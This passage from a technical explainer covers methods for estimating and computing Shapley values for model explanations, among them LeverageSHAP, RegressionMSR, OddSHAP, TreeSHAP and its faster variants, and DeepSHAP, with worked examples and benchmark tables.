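The scores for each coalition size therefore add up to 1, so LeverageSHAP can draw a size between 1 and $M-1$ with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. With 30 features, KernelSHAP draws a coalition of 1 or 29 features 26% of the time, compared with 7% for LeverageSHAP. KernelSHAP draws a coalition of 15 features 1.7% of the time, compared with 3.4% for LeverageSHAP. The regression reweights the sampled values so that it still estimates the Shapley values. LeverageSHAP also uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

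The number of coalition values it needs for a given quality of fit grows roughly as $M \log M$. If the fit's squared error is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, the estimates satisfy

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ measures how poorly an additive function describes the game. It compares the squared error of the best additive fit with the variation that the fit captures. The three-feature game has a $\gamma$ of 1.2. On four real datasets with 4 to 12 features, the median was between 0.14 and 0.40, so the guarantee would usually be tighter there. Musco and Witter note that Tyler Chen and colleagues have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

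In its developers' tests on eight datasets, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP on average. A limited background sample introduces random errors into the coalition values. When the developers added such errors, LeverageSHAP kept its advantage if the errors were small or moderate but lost most of it if they were large.

### RegressionMSR

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replace the additive function with a more flexible one, usually a set of boosted decision trees. The trees take a coalition as a row of ones and zeros and predict its value. Fast algorithms can compute the exact Shapley values of the trees, but these will differ from those of the original game wherever the trees are inaccurate. RegressionMSR therefore adds a correction, using the additivity axiom:

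$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f)$$

The first term on the right comes from the fitted function $f$. The method estimates the second by applying maximum sample reuse, the reweighted average from the previous section, to the differences between the true and fitted values. The variance then depends on the size of these differences instead of the size of the coalition values, and the differences are much smaller if the trees fit well.

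Suppose the fitted function captures everything in the three-feature game except the 12-point interaction among all three features. The fitted function's Shapley values are (20, 30, 0). The remainder is a game worth 12 for the full coalition and 0 for every other, so its Shapley values are (4, 4, 4). Adding the two sets of values gives the Shapley values of the original game, (24, 34, 4).

Trees fit their training data too closely, so correcting them with the same coalitions would understate their errors. Witter and colleagues divide the sample into ten parts, train on nine, correct with the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for correction once. The average of the ten results is unbiased. Training and correcting with all the samples is 2.6 to 9.9 times faster with trees, but typically gives 1.8 times the error.

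With 40 coalition values per feature, the tree version's average error over eight datasets was 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than that of sampling orderings. For the datasets with 30 or more features, however, the models being explained were random forests. This allowed comparison with exact answers but probably also made the games easier for trees to fit.

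### PolySHAP and OddSHAP

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) keeps KernelSHAP's regression and adds interaction terms. Each added term is 1 if a coalition includes every feature in a particular group and 0 otherwise. After fitting the coefficients, PolySHAP divides each one equally among the features in its group, as in the proof that the Shapley value is unique.

When every coalition is evaluated, this method gives the exact Shapley values of the original game, whichever interactions the analyst included. This is because the best additive fit to the polynomial is also the best additive fit to the game, as long as the polynomial contains all the single-feature terms. A poor choice of interactions can therefore make the estimates noisier, but they still converge to the true Shapley values without a separate correction.

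*PolySHAP* also proves that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a paired regression that includes every two-feature interaction. This extends Mayer and Wüthrich's finding that paired KernelSHAP is exact when no interaction involves more than two features. The equivalence holds because adding the two-feature terms improves only the even part of the fit, which doesn't affect the Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues proved the same for higher orders, so adding four-feature interactions to a paired fit with all interactions of up to three features doesn't change the estimates either.

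Three-feature interactions can change the estimates, but there are many of them. A regression with all interactions of up to three features has 4,525 terms for 30 features and 36,050 terms for 60. The computing time grows with the square of the number of terms.

OddSHAP fits only the odd part of the game and only the interactions that appear to matter. It uses Fourier terms, which equal 1 if a coalition contains an even number of a group's features and −1 if it contains an odd number:

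$$\chi_G(S) = (-1)^{|S \cap G|}$$

Swapping a coalition for its complement changes the sign of this term if the group has an odd number of features and leaves it alone otherwise. Groups of one, three, five and so on therefore describe the odd part completely. If $\beta_G$ is the coefficient of each term, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{G \ni i,\; |G| \text{ odd}} \frac{\beta_G}{|G|}$$

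The three-feature game needs only four such terms. Their coefficients are −11.5, −16.5 and −1.5 for the single features and −1.5 for all three together, so feature 1's Shapley value is $-2(-11.5 - 1.5/3) = 24$.

OddSHAP shrinks its regression mainly by selecting interactions, since leaving out the even terms removes only 435 of the 4,525 terms for 30 features. It first fits boosted trees to the paired samples and picks the odd interactions with the largest coefficients. It then fits a new regression with those interactions and all the single features, allowing about one term for every ten coalition values. It uses the trees only to choose which terms to include, so their errors do not pass directly into the final estimates.

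With 10,000 coalition values and about 1,000 terms, the added interactions reduced the error by a factor of at least 6 compared with LeverageSHAP, and by a factor of 62 on the cancer dataset. Adding too many interactions caused overfitting and made the estimates worse. The regression's running time also grows with the cube of the number of coalition values, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions for large samples.

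### How the estimators compare

Fumagalli and colleagues tested these methods on eight games with 14 to 101 players. Two came from neural networks, one classifying film reviews and the other images, and six came from XGBoost models. They explained 30 predictions in each game. The results below are for about 100 coalition values per player. A lower average rank is better, and the last two columns give the mean squared error for the film reviews (14 players) and for NHANES, a health survey dataset with 79 features:

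| Method | Average rank | Film reviews | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 0.000046 | 0.000058 |
| RegressionMSR | 2.62 | 0.000031 | 0.00024 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.25 | 0.000077 | 0.00062 |
| PolySHAP, up to three-feature interactions | 3.25 | 0.000080 | No result |
| Boosted trees without correction | 5.00 | 0.00036 | 0.00070 |
| Sampling orderings | 5.62 | 0.00062 | 0.0035 |
| SVARM | 6.75 | 0.00037 | 0.040 |
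| Maximum sample reuse | 7.75 | 0.00075 | 0.047 |

On NHANES, OddSHAP's error was about one-sixtieth that of sampling orderings. Sampling orderings would need roughly 350,000 coalition values to match the accuracy OddSHAP reached with 5,864. Each coalition value was an average over 50 background rows, so even OddSHAP needed nearly 300,000 model evaluations per prediction.

PolySHAP could not run at this order on the four games with 60 or more players, so its average rank covers only the four smaller games. The same is true of FFD-RD, which evaluates a fixed set of coalitions instead of a random sample. The size of this set grows with the square of the number of players. FFD-RD had the lowest error on the cancer data but did badly on both neural networks. It assumes no interactions among five or more features, and Fumagalli and colleagues found that such interactions were small in the tree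 models but substantial in the neural networks.

OddSHAP came first in the four largest games and second in the other four. All four wins were on XGBoost models, for which TreeSHAP can compute exact values, and the researchers used those values to measure the errors. General-purpose estimators are most useful for models that lack a fast exact method. In the two neural-network games, RegressionMSR had the lowest error, with OddSHAP close behind. Those games had only 14 and 16 players because the researchers had to evaluate every coalition to compute the exact values. OddSHAP's large advantage in bigger games therefore remains untested on neural networks.

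*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* uses its error formula to design another estimator, EASE. EASE uses a first batch of coalitions to choose how often to sample each coalition size and which function to fit. It then draws a second batch to compute the estimate. In the paper's tests, EASE had lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of coalition values.

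### When each evaluation is expensive

Flexible functions need more data to fit, so the ranking of estimators changes when there are only a few coalition values per feature. With fewer than ten per feature, OddSHAP skips its regression, returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees, and is about as accurate as RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP. Witter and colleagues report that RegressionMSR with trees does worse than KernelSHAP when samples are very small. ProxySPEX, which also fits boosted trees but keeps only their strongest interactions, does better than KernelSHAP with up to about five values per feature and worse with more.

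Musco and Witter tested the simpler regressions at these sizes. With five coalition values per feature, LeverageSHAP's error was 29% lower than that of the library's KernelSHAP on NHANES and 47% lower on a dataset about crime in US communities. With ten per feature, the average errors, relative to the size of the Shapley values, were as follows:

| Method | NHANES | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP without pairing | 0.054 | 0.118 |
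| KernelSHAP in the `shap` library | 0.0071 | 0.023 |
| Sampling orderings | 0.0057 | 0.029 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.0051 | 0.014 |

The library's KernelSHAP did better than sampling orderings on one of the two datasets and worse on the other, so it was no more reliable here, even though Lundberg and Lee had presented regression as the more efficient approach. At this sample size, whether KernelSHAP uses pairing matters much more than the choice between KernelSHAP and sampling orderings.

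Even ten values per feature may be too many when, for instance, each value requires retraining a model or paying for a call to a large language model. *ShaplEIG* (2026) addresses these cases with Bayesian experimental design, in which the results so far determine which coalition to evaluate next. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates unseen values along with their uncertainty, and its experiments use at most 512 coalition values. *ShapleyOG* (2026) also chooses coalitions adaptively, using Gaussian processes for odd functions. LeverageSHAP instead sets its sampling probabilities before evaluating any coalition and gives all coalitions of the same size an equal chance, so it cannot concentrate on a group of features that appears to interact.

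## TreeSHAP: exact values for decision tree ensembles

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles, such as XGBoost models and random forests, without sampling. It uses the splits, leaf values and training counts stored in the trees. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the algorithm in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* and added it to XGBoost, which had previously used the Saabas method to explain single predictions. TreeSHAP is fast because a tree's output is a sum over its leaves, and each leaf defines a simple game.

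### One leaf at a time

A row reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the path from the root, so the leaf's part of the expected output is its value multiplied by one factor for each feature on that path. For a known feature, the factor is 1 if the row passes every test on that feature and 0 otherwise. For an absent feature, the factor is the share of training rows that took the branch towards the leaf.

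In the fever-and-cough tree, only the leaf for patients with both symptoms has a value other than zero. Half of the training patients have a fever, and half of those also have a cough. When neither symptom is known, the leaf contributes 80 × ½ × ½ = 20. Learning that the patient has a fever replaces one ½ with 1 and so doubles the contribution, and learning about the cough does the same:

$$v(S) = 20 \cdot 2^{|S|}$$

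This gives the familiar values of 20, 40, 40 and 80. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, write the game for any leaf as

$$v(S) = R \prod_{i \in S} q_i$$

where $R$ is the leaf's contribution when every feature is absent. The multiplier $q_i$ is 1 divided by the training share for feature $i$ if the row passes the leaf's tests on that feature, and 0 if it fails. A feature that is not on the path has a multiplier of 1 and gets no credit from the leaf. A path with six splits therefore involves at most six players, even in a model with thousands of columns.

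The product form also makes it easy to average over feature orders. Suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. If fever arrives at time $p$, the probability that cough is already there is also $p$. Cough then multiplies the leaf's contribution by 2 with probability $p$ and leaves it alone otherwise, for an average factor of $1 + p$. Fever's arrival doubles whatever is there, so it adds $20(1+p)$ on average. Averaging over all possible arrival times gives its Shapley value:

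$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \int_0^1 20(1+p)\,dp = 30$$

The same argument works for any leaf:

$$\phi_i = R\,(q_i - 1) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p + p\,q_j)\,dp$$

Leaves that the patient does not reach count too. In Model B, the second tree from the section on the axioms, patients with only a cough have a risk of 10. For a patient with both symptoms, the cough-only leaf has $R = 2.5$, with a multiplier of 2 for cough and 0 for fever. Adding up the two leaves with non-zero values gives the SHAP values found earlier:

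| Leaf | Value | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 90 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Cough only | 10 | −3.75 | 1.25 |
| Total | | 30 | 35 |

If an ensemble adds or averages its trees' outputs, the same sum extends over all the trees by the additivity axiom. A forest that returns a majority vote does neither, and computing exact values for it can be intractable.

### The original algorithm

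Lundberg and colleagues (2018) first describe a slow method that computes the value of one coalition at a time. In each tree, it starts at the root and follows the patient's branch whenever a split uses a feature in the coalition. When a split uses any other feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of training rows that went down each. With $T$ trees, at most $L$ leaves per tree and $M$ features, computing the values of all coalitions takes time proportional to $TL2^M$.

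TreeSHAP covers all the coalitions in a single pass through each tree. On the way down, it keeps a running list of how much weight flows towards the current node, with one entry for each coalition size. It needs separate entries because the Shapley weights depend on coalition size. Two operations maintain the list:

- EXTEND adds a feature when the path reaches a new split. Coalitions without the feature have their weight multiplied by the training share of the branch, and coalitions with it have their weight multiplied by 1 or 0.
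- UNWIND removes a feature from the list. At a leaf, the algorithm removes each feature in turn to find out what that feature adds. It also uses UNWIND when a path splits on the same feature twice, so that "over 40" and "over 60" count as one player, age.

For the leaf that holds patients with both symptoms, unwinding fever leaves two entries, one for the coalition without cough and one for the coalition with it. Half of the weight reaches the leaf when the coalition excludes cough, and all of it does when cough is included. Each coalition has a Shapley weight of ½, so the entries are ¼ and ½, and their sum is ¾. Knowing about the fever raises its factor from ½ to 1, a gain of ½. Fever's Shapley value is therefore 80 × ¾ × ½ = 30.

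A path in a tree of depth $D$ has at most $D$ features, and unwinding each one takes at most $D$ steps, so the total time is proportional to $TLD^2$. It is no longer exponential in the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features in 0.08 seconds, while the slow method would have to evaluate about $10^{30}$ coalitions.

Exact values also have no sampling error. In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues applied TreeSHAP to three medical datasets and estimated that sampling would have taken years of computing time to produce equally stable results, even for the smallest dataset.

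### With and without background data

Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the version described so far, needs only the trees. A second variant fills in absent features from a set of background rows and computes the marginal value function exactly for those rows. It compares the row being explained with one background row at a time.

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give an example with three features. A leaf with a value of 4 requires an age under 55, a blood sugar reading of at least 75 and a cholesterol reading under 210:

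| Test | Patient | Background row | Needed to reach the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 55 | 35, passes | 60, fails | Age must be known |
| Sugar at least 75 | 60, fails | 80, passes | Sugar must be absent |
| Cholesterol under 210 | 200, passes | 180, passes | Nothing |

The leaf contributes 4 to any coalition that includes age but not sugar. If age is added before sugar, age raises the leaf's contribution by 4 and sugar then lowers it by 4. If sugar is added first, neither feature changes the contribution. Averaging the two orders gives age +2 and sugar −2. If both rows failed the same test, no coalition could reach the leaf.

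In general, suppose that reaching a leaf of value $w$ requires $a$ features to be known and $b$ to be absent. Each of the $a$ features gets the first amount below, and each of the $b$ features gets the second:

$$\frac{w}{a\binom{a+b}{a}}, \qquad -\frac{w}{b\binom{a+b}{b}}$$

The variant repeats this for every background row and averages the results, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows, but Nadel and Wettenstein reported in 2025 that the library used only the first 100 rows of a larger background dataset, without displaying a warning. This matters most when the rows are sorted, for instance by date, because the first 100 may then be unrepresentative.

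Since version 0.47, the library has by default used background data when the user supplies it and path-dependent TreeSHAP otherwise. Omitting this optional data can therefore change the value function and the resulting attributions. XGBoost's own prediction function returns path-dependent values.

### The layout of the tree

Published descriptions of path-dependent TreeSHAP conflict on what it estimates. Lundberg and colleagues presented it in 2018 as a way to estimate the conditional value function, but in their 2020 paper they describe it as an approximation to the marginal value function. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) calls it "Conditional TreeSHAP". A small change to the fever-and-cough data shows that its estimates can differ from both value functions.

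Suppose half of all patients have a fever and half have a cough, as before, but 80% of patients with either symptom also have the other. The tree still predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Now 40% of patients have both, so the average risk is 32, leaving 48 points to divide for a patient with both symptoms. The tree can check fever first or cough first without changing any prediction:

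| | Path-dependent, fever first | Path-dependent, cough first | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither known | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Fever known | 64 | 40 | 64 | 40 |
| Cough known | 40 | 64 | 64 | 40 |
| Both known | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **SHAP value of fever** | 36 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| **SHAP value of cough** | 12 | 36 | 24 | 24 |

The fever-first tree stores the share of all patients who have a fever, 50%, and the share of fever patients who have a cough, 80%. When only fever is known, the algorithm uses the 80% and gets the conditional value, 64. When only cough is known, it uses the 50% and gets the marginal value, 40, because the tree doesn't store how common fever is among patients with a cough. The algorithm therefore mixes the two value functions in a way that depends on the tree's layout.

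Fever and cough have identical roles in the data and in the predictions, yet one layout gives fever three times as much credit as cough and the other does the reverse. Splitting first on either feature would reduce the training error equally, so the order of the columns in the data file could decide which layout the tree has. Path-dependent TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for both layouts, but each layout defines a different game.

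In an ensemble, the differences may partly cancel. A forest with equal numbers of fever-first and cough-first trees would give each symptom 24 points. But this balance isn't guaranteed, because one of two correlated features often comes first in most trees. The marginal variant avoids the problem because it depends only on the model's predictions.

Like the marginal version, path-dependent TreeSHAP always gives zero to a feature that no tree uses, so it can't show, as conditional values can, whether an unused feature is informative about the prediction. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the method can explain equivalent trees differently, but call it the most widely used version because it is fast. For an audit, or for comparing two models, using background data is usually worth the extra computation.

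### Faster path-dependent algorithms

Later algorithms compute the same path-dependent values in less time. The table shows how the time to explain one row grows for each:

| Algorithm | Time per row | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | $TLD^2$ | Rounding errors in very deep trees |
| FastTreeSHAP v2 | $TLD$ | Preparation time grows exponentially with depth |
| Linear TreeSHAP | $TLD$ | Severe rounding errors in deep trees |
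| TreeGrad-Shap | $TLD$ | Slower in practice than Quadrature-TreeSHAP |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | $TL$ | Approximate for paths with more than 16 features |

FastTreeSHAP has two versions. The first does the same work as TreeSHAP with less overhead. The second prepares a table for each tree and reuses it for every row, so it works best with many rows to explain and shallow trees. GPUTreeSHAP runs the original TreeSHAP method on graphics processors. It splits the ensemble into root-to-leaf paths and groups paths of similar length so that the processor can handle many at once. It does not support trees with a depth greater than 32.

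Linear TreeSHAP represents each leaf's game as a polynomial. For the leaf with both symptoms, the polynomial is $20(2+y)^2$, where the powers of $y$ separate coalitions by size. Removing fever's factor leaves $20(2+y) = 40 + 20y$. The coefficient 40 is for the coalition with cough and 20 is for the one without, and their average is 30. In larger games, the coefficients are averaged with unequal weights that depend on coalition size.

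To save time, the algorithm stores the polynomial's values at several points instead of its coefficients, and recovers the coefficients at the end by inverting a matrix. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, show that this last step is numerically unstable. The matrix's condition number, which measures how much the inversion can magnify rounding errors, exceeds 100,000 at depth 20 and grows exponentially with depth. In their tests, the numerical error of Linear TreeSHAP was up to $10^{15}$ times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

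TreeGrad-Shap evaluates the integral over $p$ by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum of the function's values at a few chosen points. With $n$ points, the rule is exact for polynomials of degree up to $2n - 1$. One point is enough for the integral of $20(1+p)$, which is 30, the function's value at $p = ½$. A path with $d$ different features gives a polynomial of degree at most $d - 1$, so $d/2$ points, rounded up, are enough. The method is stable because every factor in the product is non-negative when $p$ is between 0 and 1. It never subtracts large, nearly equal numbers, which is how TreeSHAP loses accuracy.

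Quadrature-TreeSHAP does the same calculation for single features but always uses eight points. The fixed number suits modern processors, which can apply one instruction to several numbers at once. Eight points give exact results for paths with up to 16 different features and approximate results for paths with more. In one benchmark model, some paths had 48 different features, which would take 24 points to integrate exactly. The results still differed from TreeGrad-Shap's by less than $2 \times 10^{-11}$ on every model where Wettenstein and colleagues compared the two methods.

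They also trained 12 XGBoost models on four datasets and timed Quadrature-TreeSHAP against TreeSHAP. It was between 1.06 and 10.59 times faster on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. These are some of the times for explaining 1,000 rows:

| Model | Trees | Depth | TreeSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, small | 100 | 6 | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| Census income, large | 1,000 | 16 | 7.8 s | 1.3 s |
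| California housing, large | 1,000 | 16 | 29.0 s | 7.7 s |
| Clothing images, deep | 1,000 | 52 | 8.3 s | 0.8 s |

On a graphics processor, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than GPUTreeSHAP on the models both could handle. For small models of depth 6, the old algorithm was already fast enough that few users would notice the difference. Accuracy in deep trees may be the more important gain. In the trees trained on clothing images, TreeSHAP's values stopped adding up to the right total beyond depth 32, while Quadrature-TreeSHAP's still did.

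XGBoost 3.3.0 replaced its earlier implementation with Quadrature-TreeSHAP, according to the release notes of 17 June 2026. The `shap` library calls XGBoost's code for path-dependent values on XGBoost models, so its users get the new algorithm by updating XGBoost.

The integral also works for other models whose coalition values are products or sums of products. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models such as Cox regression, which predicts how long people survive. The method accepts a baseline or background data and calculates in advance how many points it needs for a chosen accuracy. For a survival model with 396,065 features, an exact explanation took about five minutes. Allowing an error of up to one millionth reduced the time to 0.36 seconds.

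### Large background datasets

The variant that uses background data is much slower when both the dataset being explained and the background dataset are large, because the original algorithm takes time proportional to $n \times m$ to explain $n$ rows against $m$ background rows. PLTreeSHAP, published in 2023, reduced this to $n + m$, and Nadel and Wettenstein's WOODELF reduced the running time further.

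For each leaf, WOODELF gives every row a binary pattern with one digit per split on the path to that leaf. The digit is 1 if the row would continue towards the leaf at that split and 0 if it would turn away. Background rows with the same pattern have the same effect on the explanation, so the algorithm only needs to count the rows with each pattern. A path with six splits has at most 64 patterns, however many background rows there are. WOODELF then calculates the leaf's contribution for each pattern an explained row could have, and looks up the right one for each row.

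Nadel and Wettenstein tested it on the KDD Cup 1999 data, a record of network connections used to study intrusion detection. They explained about 3 million rows using 4.9 million background rows and an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 6. An asterisk marks an estimated time:

| Software | Path-dependent | Background data |
|---|---|---|
| `shap` library | 51 minutes | 8 years* |
| FastTreeSHAP v2 | 373 seconds | Not available |
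| PLTreeSHAP | Not available | 44 minutes |
| GPUTreeSHAP, on a graphics processor | 7.9 seconds | 3 months* |
| WOODELF | 96 seconds | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF, on a graphics processor | 3.3 seconds | 16 seconds |

Few analysts need 4.9 million background rows. Using a random sample of 1,000 would cut the estimated time from 8 years to roughly 14 hours but introduce some sampling error. WOODELF makes sampling unnecessary when the trees are shallow, but its preparation time grows roughly as $3^D$, which is 729 at depth 6 and 43 million at depth 16. The older methods can be faster for very deep trees or small datasets.

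shapiq, a Python package for Shapley values and interactions, chooses between algorithms on this basis. It uses Quadrature-TreeSHAP for path-dependent values. For background data, it switches to WOODELF, if the user has installed it, when the number of explained rows times the number of background rows reaches 100,000. Explaining 100 rows against a background of 1,000 is just enough. In its developers' measurements, the break-even point ranged from about 10,000 for small ensembles to a million for large forests. Well below that point, WOODELF's preparation made it up to hundreds of times slower.

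### Interactions between features

TreeSHAP can also report interactions separately instead of including them in each feature's total. For every pair of features, SHAP interaction values average how much more the two add together than they add separately, and then give half to each feature. What remains of a feature's SHAP value is its main effect. The patient with both symptoms, in the original data, gets this matrix:

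| | Fever | Cough | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Cough | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The four entries inside the matrix add up to 60, the full difference from the average risk. In their 2020 paper, Lundberg and colleagues used these interaction values to study a model of mortality in the United States. Being male always raised the predicted risk, but the interaction with age showed that the gap between men and women was largest at about age 60. Ordinary SHAP values did not show this pattern clearly.

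Interaction values take longer to compute because the original algorithm runs twice for each feature, once with that feature fixed as known and once with it fixed as absent. Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 3.8 to 58 times faster than the original algorithm on a CPU. On a GPU, it was slower than GPUTreeSHAP for 3 of the 11 models tested with both.

### Log-odds and probabilities

For a yes-or-no outcome, the outputs of the trees in an XGBoost or LightGBM classifier add up to the log-odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, where $P$ is the predicted probability. A logistic function then converts the total into a probability. By default, the `shap` library explains the total before this conversion, so the SHAP values are in log-odds.

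A SHAP value of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Going from −2 to −1 in log-odds raises the probability from 12% to 27%, whereas going from 2 to 3 raises it only from 88% to 95%. Converting the base value to a probability also doesn't generally give the average predicted probability. If half of the patients have log-odds of −4 and the other half have log-odds of 0, the base value is −2, which converts to 12%, but the average predicted probability is 26%.

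Explaining probabilities instead of log-odds changes the cooperative game and can create interactions. Suppose a reference patient with neither of two symptoms has log-odds of −4, and each symptom adds 2. In log-odds, each symptom has a SHAP value of 2 and there is no interaction. In probabilities, the first symptom raises the risk from 1.8% to 11.9%, and the second raises it to 50%. Each symptom therefore adds 10.1 percentage points if it comes first and 38.1 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 24.1 points. Both explanations are correct, but only the one in probabilities includes an interaction, of 28 points.

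After the logistic conversion, the prediction is no longer a sum of the trees' outputs, so TreeSHAP cannot explain the probability by treating each tree separately and adding the results. The library can explain probabilities only if the user supplies background data. A user who has log-odds values can still add them to the base value and convert the total to get the predicted probability. Converting each value separately does not work, because a SHAP value of 2 would become 88%, which is not the symptom's contribution to the probability.

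The units also depend on the software that trained the model. Random forests from scikit-learn, a Python library, return probabilities directly, so a SHAP value of 0.3 adds 30 percentage points to the predicted probability. In an XGBoost classifier with the default settings, a SHAP value of 0.3 multiplies the predicted odds by 1.35.

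## Neural networks: DeepSHAP, gradient methods and trained explainers

TreeSHAP relies on the leaves of decision trees, so it does not apply to neural networks. A network passes its inputs through layers that mostly compute weighted sums and then apply a simple non-linear function to each sum $h$, most commonly the ReLU, $\max(0, h)$. Exact Shapley values are generally intractable for large networks, and sampling and regression estimators often need hundreds or thousands of model evaluations per prediction. Faster methods use the network's layers or gradients, or train a second network to produce the attributions.

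A network with two inputs and one ReLU is enough to show how these methods differ:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The prediction is 2 for the input (2, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). With only $x_1$ known the output is 1, and with only $x_2$ known it is 0. So $x_1$ contributes 1 if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, while $x_2$ contributes 0 if first and 1 if second. The exact Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5).

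### Passing multipliers backwards

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced alongside KernelSHAP, adapts an earlier method called DeepLIFT. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed DeepLIFT to explain how a network's output on an input differs from its output on a baseline:

1. Run the network on the input and on the baseline, and record how much each neuron's value changes.
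2. Give each operation a multiplier, the contribution per unit of change in its input. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For a function of one input, such as a ReLU, the multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input. This is the Rescale rule.
3. Work back from the output, multiplying along each path to a feature and adding up the paths.
4. Multiply the result by the feature's own change from the baseline.

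In the example, the sum inside the ReLU rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and the ReLU's output rises by 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. Multiplying this by the rise in each input, 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, gives attributions of (1.33, 0.67). Once the network has made its predictions, a single backward pass gives every feature's attribution.

DeepLIFT can give credit to an input where the gradient is zero because it uses changes from a baseline instead of gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, which acts as an OR when the inputs are 0 or 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, but the Rescale rule gives each input 1/2, which is also its Shapley value for the baseline (0, 0).

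Lundberg and Lee's version defines each component's multipliers using the Shapley values of its inputs. This extends the method to components with several inputs, such as max pooling, which passes on the largest of a group of values. If the values are 5, 4 and 0, and all three are 0 in the baseline, their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0.

### Why DeepSHAP is not exact

Sarpong and Commey write that DeepSHAP is exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. The two-input network meets this description, but DeepSHAP gives (1.33, 0.67) instead of (1.5, 0.5).

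The two inputs add up to 3, but the output is 2, because it takes one unit of input to reach the ReLU's threshold. Whichever feature is added first contributes one unit less than its value. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so it subtracts half a unit from each feature's attribution. The Rescale rule instead divides the unit in proportion to the inputs, subtracting 2/3 from the attribution of $x_1$ and 1/3 from that of $x_2$.

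DeepSHAP handles a weighted sum or a ReLU correctly on its own, but its error comes from combining them. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, point out that Shapley values do not generally obey a chain rule. Lundberg and Lee label the last step of their derivation a linear approximation. The survey's claim holds when every ReLU stays on the same side of its threshold for all coalitions, because the network is then linear on every input used in the calculation.

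Sundararajan and Najmi show that DeepSHAP's result can also depend on how a network carries out a calculation. Suppose the network computes $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. If it multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then by $x_3$, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to $x_3$ and a quarter to each of the others. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets half the credit instead. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each in both cases.

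### One baseline or many

The original DeepSHAP used the average input as its only baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, corrected this by computing attributions against each background row and averaging the results. This is the right way to obtain marginal Shapley values, provided the attributions for each row are themselves accurate. Suppose the background for the ReLU network consists of the rows (0, 0) and (2, 2):

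| Baseline | DeepSHAP | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Average of both results | 0.67, −0.17 | 0.75, −0.25 |
| The average row, (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The average prediction for the two background rows is 1.5, so the attributions should add up to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With the average row as the baseline, they add up to 1. Averaging the attributions over both rows corrects the total but leaves the Rescale error from the first row. Adding more background rows would not remove errors of this kind.

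A single baseline also gives no credit to any feature that matches it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a network to classify small colour photographs and explained its predictions using an all-black image as the baseline. Dark pixels got almost no credit, even where they formed part of the object, because they hardly differed from the baseline. When 1,000 random training images were used as baselines instead, dark regions received substantial credit.

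The background rows also determine what the prediction is compared with. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man will die within 15 years. When the background rows come from the general population, his age and sex account for much of the prediction. When they come from other older men, his sex no longer matters, his age matters less, and his physical activity matters much more.

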